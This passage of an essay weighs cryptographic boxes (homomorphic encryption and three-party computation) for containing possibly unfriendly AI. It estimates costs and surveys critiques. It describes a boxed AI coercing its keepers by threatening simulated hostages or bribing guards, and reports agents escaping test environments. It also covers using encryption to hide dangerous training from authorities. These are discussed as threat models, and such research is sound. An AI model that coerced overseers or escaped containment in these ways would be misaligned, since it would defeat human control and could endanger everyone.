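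Suppose an operator wants 1,000 tokens, or about two pages of text, from Llama 3 8B. Without encryption, a GPU has to read every weight once per token. The weights take up 16 gigabytes, and an A100 can read about two terabytes per second, so each token takes at least 8 milliseconds. The whole text takes about 8 seconds at best.

Under FHE, at 5.2 minutes per token, the same GPU would need 3.6 days, about 40,000 times as long. The server processor would need 95 days.

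For three-party MPC, the time can only be a rough estimate, based on the procedure with three sites. Each site multiplies its own shares just as an ordinary computer multiplies numbers. If a share takes up eight bytes, each site has to store 64 gigabytes, which fit on one A100 and take about 31 milliseconds to read. When a calculation adds up thousands of products, the sites can add them while they are still on parabolas and then move only the total back onto a line, so they send many fewer messages.

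By this count, the sites have to move on the order of ten million results back onto a line for each token. To do this, each pair of sites sends about 240 megabytes in each direction, which takes about 0.02 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second cable.

The remaining overhead is time spent waiting for messages. The sites can prepare their random masks in advance, but each layer of multiplications needs one exchange of messages before the next can start. Fan and colleagues' model has a depth of about 1,300, plus seven matrix steps in each of its 32 layers, so each token needs about 1,500 exchanges. If the sites are as far apart as the Earth's diameter, light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel between them, and the exchanges add about a minute per token. At one kilometre, the minimum distance that Terrisse recommends, they add less than a hundredth of a second.

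| Method | Hardware | Time for 1,000 tokens | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the clear | One A100 | 8 seconds | None |
| FHE with readable weights | One A100 | 3.6 days | 40,000 times |
| MPC, sites 1 km apart | Three A100s | 1 minute | 7 times |
| MPC, sites an Earth's diameter apart | Three A100s | 17 hours | 8,000 times |

The MPC figures are lower bounds. Rounding the results of multiplications would take further exchanges, and network equipment adds delays. Cables also follow the Earth's surface, and light travels about a third more slowly in glass than in a vacuum. An exchange between opposite sides of the world would therefore take about 0.1 seconds, and the 17 hours would become 42.

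One working system was much slower than the estimate for nearby sites. *PUMA* (2023) reports MPC inference with LLaMA-7B, a slightly smaller model, at five minutes per token. At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take three and a half days, about as long as under FHE.

The estimate also assumes that the sites compute with whole numbers. Terrisse's version works on single bits, and a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about a dozen layers of AND gates. With sites an Earth's diameter apart, the exchanges alone would then take at least 12 minutes per token, or more than eight days for 1,000 tokens. Protecting the messages for the roughly four trillion AND gates per token would use up about 12 terabytes of one-time pad. With whole numbers, the sites would need only about a gigabyte of pad per token, so an operator who wanted to run a neural network should choose the whole-number version.

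The design in *FHE can't save us* runs MPC on top of FHE, and the paper assumes that this makes a box at least 100 times slower than FHE alone. Terrisse, who uses MPC instead of FHE, replied that his approach is several orders of magnitude faster. The estimate supports his claim when the sites are close together, but over long distances communication delay removes most of the advantage.

### What the FHE measurements leave out

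The systems above are meant to protect a customer's prompt, so the server can read the model's weights. A box has to hide the weights. The timings by Fan and colleagues suggest how much time this would add. In one layer, about 28 billion multiplications of encrypted data by readable weights took 5.3 seconds. The attention step, in which the model relates tokens to one another, multiplies encrypted data by encrypted data. Its 134 million multiplications took 0.8 seconds, so each one took about 30 times as long.

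If computing with encrypted weights were equally slow, a whole layer would take roughly 15 times as long. With a similar slowdown, 1,000 tokens would take nearly two months instead of 3.6 days. At 900 bytes each, the weights would also fill about seven terabytes, the combined memory of about 90 A100s. The MPC estimate above needs no such adjustment because it already includes splitting the weights into shares.

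The customer also does some of the work in these systems. Fan and colleagues have the customer convert the prompt into numbers, and they exclude this step from their timing. In a box, nobody may read the tokens as the model generates them, so the evaluator would have to pick each token from more than 100,000 candidates under encryption, then look up that token's numbers in a table without knowing which entry it needs.

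Tuning the approximations is more awkward. A polynomial that imitates a function is accurate only over a limited range, so both groups first ran the unencrypted model on sample texts to see how large its internal numbers became. An operator cannot do this with a program too dangerous to run unencrypted. They could allow for a much wider range, but the computation would take longer. In tests by Yu and colleagues on an ordinary processor, turning about 1,000 scores into proportions took 31 seconds for scores between −8 and 8, and 118 seconds for scores between −128 and 128.

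### Faster hardware

In Yu and colleagues' tests, an A100 GPU was 26 times as fast as the server processor. Researchers have also designed chips specifically for FHE, including two designs from 2022 that You and colleagues cite, but none of the three groups timed one. You and colleagues used GPUs, which anyone can buy and program.

*FHE can't save us* concedes that breakthroughs in chips and algorithms might reduce the slowdown to between 10 and 100 times. Reaching 100 times would require a chip 400 times as fast as the A100 in the example, even with unencrypted weights. If the weights are encrypted too, their size becomes an obstacle, because a model that writes one token at a time spends most of its time reading weights from memory. If encryption makes the weights 440 times larger, a chip with the same memory speed would run the model at least 440 times slower, however fast it calculates.

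Smaller ciphertexts would lower this limit. Generating many texts at once would also lower it, because the chip could use each weight several times after reading it. Christiano's hope of a factor of 100 therefore depends on better encryption as well as better chips.

### Training a model inside the box

Training takes far more computation than running the finished model. For each token of training text, the computer runs the network forwards, then works backwards to find out how to adjust each weight. Together, these two steps take about three times as much computation as the forward run alone. A model of this size may train on 15 trillion tokens, which would take about 45 billion times the computation needed to read a 1,000-token text. Encryption does not change this ratio, but it multiplies the already enormous amount of computation that training requires.

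At the speed You et al. measured for prompts, training Llama 3 8B would take about a million years on one H100, or ten years on 100,000 of them if the work were divided perfectly. These estimates assume unencrypted weights. In a box, the weights are encrypted and training changes them at every step. Encrypting the weights makes the computation 15 times slower, so 100,000 GPUs would need about 150 years.

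More machines would not remove the whole delay, because each adjustment of the weights has to wait for the one before it. If eight H100s need 25 seconds to run the network forwards, one adjustment takes about 75 seconds, and a million adjustments take more than two years. Three MPC sites an Earth's diameter apart would spend nearly six years waiting for messages. If the sites were a kilometre apart, the wait would be about four hours, although the calculations would take much longer.

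The conclusion of *FHE can't save us* applies mainly to encrypting an AI's entire development, from training to safety tests, because that is what the post is about. Christiano's box only has to run an existing program.

### Agents with tools and memory

Besides producing text, an AI agent runs code, searches files, takes notes and decides what to do next based on what it finds. All of this would have to happen inside the box, without the advantages of a fixed network.

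The memory that a language model uses for its own text is manageable because it grows by one entry per token, in a known place, and the model reads all of it each time. Yu and colleagues estimated that a token takes 5.2 minutes after 512 tokens and 6.8 minutes after about 8,000. A collection of files is harder to handle because the agent chooses which one to open, so the evaluator would have to go through the whole collection for every read. For 500 megabytes, that would take the 46 days of processor time calculated above.

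Three MPC sites could do this read much faster. The four billion selections form only 29 layers, so even sites an Earth's diameter apart would spend little more than a second waiting for messages. Sending the data over a 100-gigabit cable would take less than another second. But a single read would use up about 12 gigabytes of one-time pad.

Running code is even harder, because a script that takes one second on a 2 GHz processor uses two billion clock cycles, which would take around 50 years on Matsuoka and colleagues' encrypted processor. The evaluator also cannot see whether the agent has chosen to run a script, open a file or keep writing. At every step, it would have to carry out all of these actions, each for the longest time the operator allows, and keep only the result of the one the agent chose.

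## Whether such a box would be useful, safe and right to build

Even if encrypted execution took little compute, an operator would still need a reason to use it. Several critics accept the cryptography but think it guards against an unlikely danger, and some worry about the harm a box could do.

### A box that returns nothing

One reader of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* asked what a box offers over not running the program. The question is hardest to answer for a box that never decrypts anything, since its owner gets no use from it. Terrisse answers that somebody may run the program anyway, and that a box would then be better than no box. Christiano had made a similar point in 2010, writing that whoever discovers the first AI, not safety researchers, decides whether it is friendly.

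The value of such a box depends on how likely it is to hold, and Terrisse's own estimate was low. In 2023 he estimated that even if he built his box and proved its perfect secrecy, and thousands of cryptographers agreed it was perfectly robust, a superintelligence looking for a flaw would have around a 95% chance of finding one. That left about a 5% chance that the box would prevent extinction. He had in mind the many ciphers that failed because of faulty implementations, and the Bell 131-B2, which leaked despite a perfect proof. The figure is a guess, but within four months he found that the quantum scheme he planned to use was flawed, which justified his caution.

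A 5% chance is better than none if someone is going to run the superintelligence anyway. But the box helps only if that person chooses to use it. Terrisse hoped to make boxes so widely available that using one would be common sense long before anyone could build a superintelligence.

A box that returns a checked answer has a more obvious use, but its success would create pressure to let the AI out. Christiano wrote in the 2010 discussion that he couldn't believe a quarantine would last long if the AI inside did productive work for society. He thought the AI would almost certainly be let out "without ever saying anything at all". The only real hope he saw was to use the AI to solve the problem of friendliness before its existence was widely known.

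Readers also suggested that a friendly AI with vast resources might box its successor while designing it, or that a society might want a prison for dangerous digital minds it did not want to kill. Another reader pointed out that a friendly AI could build the prison itself. These uses arise only after someone has solved the alignment problem, so they give little reason to build a box now.

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic alignment research agenda (2018) and davidad's list of core AI safety problems (2023) both link to Christiano's post. Christiano later wrote that he no longer found the proposal interesting.

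### Christiano's later assessment

He gave his reasons in a forum thread about offering a prize for practical homomorphic encryption. He doubted that side-channel attacks by extremely sophisticated AI would be an important part of the problem. He thought developers would probably deploy AI systems widely, or use them inside their own companies, in ways that let the systems cause plenty of trouble. He expected this to happen well before an AI confined to very limited uses could transform the world.

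He also thought the slowdown would be unacceptable, and that even a tenfold one was "pushing it a whole lot". He expected protection against side channels to come from ordinary measures with orders of magnitude less overhead. Developers would also need to be careful about what they did with an AI's outputs and how far they let it pursue plans that nobody understood. He thought almost any investment in security or cryptography, even one unrelated to AI, would probably do more good than the prize.

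Another participant described a cheaper box that engineers could build with existing equipment. Data would enter through a data diode, a link that carries signals in only one direction. The test computer would sit in a Faraday cage, and its owners would reset it completely after each test. The program would run unencrypted, so any leak from the cage could reveal information about it. But the box would run ordinary software at full speed and stop most of the escapes that people have reason to expect from present systems.

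The three-computer design in *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* weakens two of Christiano's objections. He had called unconditional security for homomorphic encryption wildly out of reach, but this design does not use homomorphic encryption. It is also much faster, although the most favourable estimate for a language model is still a sevenfold slowdown, close to the tenfold slowdown that Christiano thought too high.

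His main argument is that a box protects the world only from programs that somebody puts in it, and most commercially valuable AI systems need to interact with people, files and networks. This argument does not depend on cost or on hardness assumptions. In 2026, AI agents from several companies escaped their test environments, and the reported causes included unpatched software and a warning that staff did not act on. Encryption does not fix either failure, and agents that need live tools and networks could not work in a cryptographic box.

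Someone might still want a box for a far more capable system in the future. Christiano did not rule out that such a system could exploit a physical leak, but he argued that by the time anyone had a system that dangerous, less confined ones would already have had the chance to do serious damage.

### Who would pay, and who would hold the key

*The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI* and its later version add an economic objection. Investors fund advanced AI because they expect companies to deploy it, and a box restricts deployment. The companies most capable of building a box therefore have the strongest financial reasons not to. The later version puts the cost of training a leading model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. With a tenfold overhead, a developer would need ten times as much computing power, while its competitors would need no more than before. The post concludes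 that developers are unlikely to accept this voluntarily and that governments are not coordinated enough to make them.

A participant in the prize thread was more optimistic about governments, arguing that containment suits policymakers' wish to keep things under control and lets AI development continue. The participant added that policymakers could start work on containment years before it is needed, and that spending on it would not make any company or country fall behind. Research into boxes slows nobody down, but a country that required its developers to use them, and so to run every model ten times more slowly, would put them at a large disadvantage.

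The same post raises a concern about what would happen if boxing worked. Whoever held the decryption keys and ran the safety tests would decide whether and when a superintelligence entered the world. The more effective the containment, the fewer people would have access. The post suggests that concentrating so much power could be as dangerous as a misaligned AI, even if the people in charge meant well.

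Much of this power would belong to anyone who owned a working superintelligence, boxed or not. The box adds secrecy, because outsiders can't inspect what it holds. The danger also depends on what the key can decrypt. The post discusses a box that eventually releases an entire AI, but a key that can decrypt only the factors of a number or a proof of a theorem gives its holder far less power.

It proposes dividing the keys among representatives of different nations or institutions, so that decryption is possible only if enough of them agree. The same people could also run the computers. Having a separate group run them would be harder to coordinate but would make it more difficult for one party to take control.

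If three governments each ran one of Terrisse's three sites, any one of them could stop the official run by switching off its computer, because every multiplication needs all three computers. But any two could secretly combine their shares, reconstruct the program and run it without the third.

### Minds as hostages

The reader who argued in 2010 that a silent AI could put moral pressure on its keepers suggested that it might create extraordinary people in its own mind and use them as leverage. Another reader considered an operator who is confident that the AI could create humanlike minds inside the box, would harm them to achieve its goals, and knows that the operator does not want them to suffer. As soon as the run starts, that operator has to reckon with minds that will die if the box is switched off and that the AI may torture until it gets out. In that position, the reader would immediately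 regret starting the run.

Christiano replied that the AI never says anything, and that the box does not add to any pressure the AI could exert in silence. He thought running the encrypted AI was no worse than having its code exist, which he agreed was probably dangerous in itself.

The rejoinder is that the operator can foresee the threat without hearing it. Another reader added that a running program makes the danger more tangible to people than stored code does. Christiano's reply also does not address the moral difference that a running program might torture someone, while stored code does not.

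However, the threat is a weak means of escape. The operator observes the same thing whether the AI is torturing a million people or counting, so carrying out the threat would not make it more believable, and an AI that cared only about getting out would gain nothing by doing so. The threat could be believable if the operator had read the code before encrypting it and found a fixed intention to take hostages. Even then, the run lasts for a set number of steps, and in Christiano's procedure the operator destroys the AI before decrypting anything, so the AI and its hostages would be gone before anyone could give in.

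One reader proposed guards without a conscience, who would not care about imaginary victims. The reply was that the AI would tempt them with something else, such as recipes for wonderful food or schemes for getting rich. This objection holds for a box that releases free text. But if the box releases only answers that pass a strict check, the AI cannot give the guards a sample, so a guard would have to open the box just in the hope of a reward.

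### The welfare of a boxed mind

The possible suffering matters even if nobody gives in to the threat. In his 2025 book on the subject, which Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics What Duties Do We Owe a Sentient Digital Mind* discusses, Nathan Rourke calls the possible abuse, exploitation and suffering of digital minds "mind crime". The AI in the box might itself be such a mind. Terrisse wrote in 2023 that nobody knows whether current AI systems are conscious, but that people may one day build some that are. It terrified him that anyone could then lock them in a box. He allowed that AI systems, which did not evolve as humans did, might not mind being cut off from the world, but he expected a cryptographic box to be useful to someone who wanted to hurt one.

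It might seem that encryption removes the problem, since nobody can find any thoughts or feelings in the numbers that the evaluator handles. In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), the forum writer jessicata argued that it probably does not. The argument assumes that an ordinary computer can be conscious if it runs the right program, such as a detailed simulation of a brain, and it develops a thought experiment by Scott Aaronson:

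1. A company employs simulated brains and decides to run them under homomorphic encryption, with the key close at hand. When it decrypts the results, it gets the same work as before, perhaps including papers about consciousness. It would be odd if encryption had removed the workers' experiences and left their work unchanged.
2. Someone moves the key away, one centimetre at a time, until it is a light-year from the computer. No single centimetre could plausibly switch consciousness off.
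3. Someone destroys the distant key. If this ended the experience at once, a mind would depend on an event a light-year away that it had no means of observing.

A mind could therefore exist in an encrypted computation that nobody can ever decrypt. Its own beliefs would be obvious to it, but an observer who knew every present physical fact could not efficiently work them out. jessicata concluded that either minds go beyond what reality efficiently determines or reality contains more information or computing power than physics describes, but did not know which.

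A reader who finds these conclusions too strange can treat them as evidence against the premises. The first step is probably the weakest. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on a machine's physical organisation, and not only on its results, could reasonably say that an encrypted run is a very different physical process. They might also doubt that ordinary computers can be conscious. But anyone who accepts that software can be conscious has little reason to think that encryption would make it unconscious.

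On that view, two of the operator's main precautions become morally serious. If the operator destroys the key before the run, nobody can ever find out how the mind is faring or rescue it. Erasing the program after the run might amount to killing it. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, a peer-reviewed article, Bradley and Saad (2025) write that AI development should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. A cryptographic box reduces the threat to humanity, but it also makes it almost impossible to check whether the system inside is being mistreated.

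An operator might partly address the risk of undetected suffering by adding a small monitor to the interpreter. The monitor would examine the program's state under encryption and, if it found signs of suffering, set an encrypted bit that froze the program for the rest of the run. Nobody outside would learn anything from this, just as nobody learns when an ordinary program finishes early. The idea resembles one response to the argument about encrypted minds, in which an observer encrypts a copy of itself under the same key and has the copy examine the mind from inside. But the monitor would need a reliable test for suffering, and nobody has one, even for AI systems that researchers can read.

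In a discussion of whole civilisations living inside encrypted computers, one commenter argued that if a civilisation could prove to outsiders that it treated its members acceptably, its refusal to do so would be a bad sign. Another participant replied that the inhabitants may not have chosen the secrecy. A boxed AI may not have chosen it either, so the operator, if anyone, should answer for the lack of evidence about the AI's welfare.

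### Hiding dangerous training

Secrecy can also protect an operator from the authorities. In *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy*, Terrisse asked whether his work could help someone train a superintelligence in secret. Today, such a person would have to assemble a hidden set of offline computers, and might run out of money or get caught. With efficient encrypted computing, they could rent much more computing power from a cloud company, which would not know what it was running.

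Terrisse concluded that ordinary homomorphic encryption is already strong enough to keep the authorities out, so perfect secrecy was not the problem. The public is protected because this encryption is too slow for training. Faster, more specialised schemes could already run neural networks, but a developer had to adapt the network to the scheme. The software he was planning would have removed this obstacle by automatically encrypting any program written for a quantum computer.

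Terrisse expected the authorities to catch most such groups earlier, because writing the code for a superintelligence would take more people and time than training it. That would not help against a group that had stolen or downloaded the code. He was unsure whether the benefits of his research outweighed this risk, and offered to stop if most people thought it did more harm than good.

His 2026 design makes the worry more pressing because it is much faster. A developer could rent one site from each of three cloud companies, and none of them would learn anything about the program. But a government could order any two of the companies to hand over their shares, and would then have the whole program. It could not do this with a homomorphic ciphertext. The underlying methods have also been public since the 1980s, so Terrisse's post probably gives a determined developer little extra help.

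Encryption does not hide the size of a job. A cloud company can see that a customer has rented 100,000 processors for a year, even if it can't tell what they are computing. Governments could therefore still enforce rules based on the amount of computation, but not rules that require an inspector to test the model. An inspector also couldn't tell a responsible operator's box from a hidden training project by looking at the encrypted data.

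### False assurance

One critic wrote in 2010 that cryptography gives a false sense of security. Christiano answered that it does so only if the cryptography is based on false assumptions. That is a fair defence of the encryption, but a proof may still make people feel safer than it should. A manager who hears that a box is provably secure may not realise that the proof does not cover the arbiter, the handling of the key or the machine that encrypted the program.

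One of Terrisse's own ethical concerns was that people would argue that superintelligences are safe when they are not, and he stressed that cryptographic boxes are never safe. He hoped that building one would make people less likely to create a superintelligence. The opposite effect seems more plausible, because a box could give developers an answer to people who asked them to stop.

Experience with the box would do little to correct overconfidence, because a box with a flaw that only a superintelligence could exploit would hold weaker programs just as well as a sound box. Terrisse thought people would soon notice if a superintelligence escaped, because it would dramatically change the world and probably make Earth uninhabitable.

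If a box has only a 5% chance of holding, a little overconfidence is enough to cancel its benefit. Suppose that, without boxes, there is a 20% chance that somebody runs a superintelligence, and that every unboxed run is fatal. If everyone who ran one used a box, the risk of extinction would fall from 20% to 19%. But if having boxes encouraged people and raised the chance of a run to 22%, the risk would be 20.9%, which is worse than having no boxes. The break-even point is just over 21%. With a box that had a 50% chance of holding, the chance of a run would have to double before the box did more harm than good.
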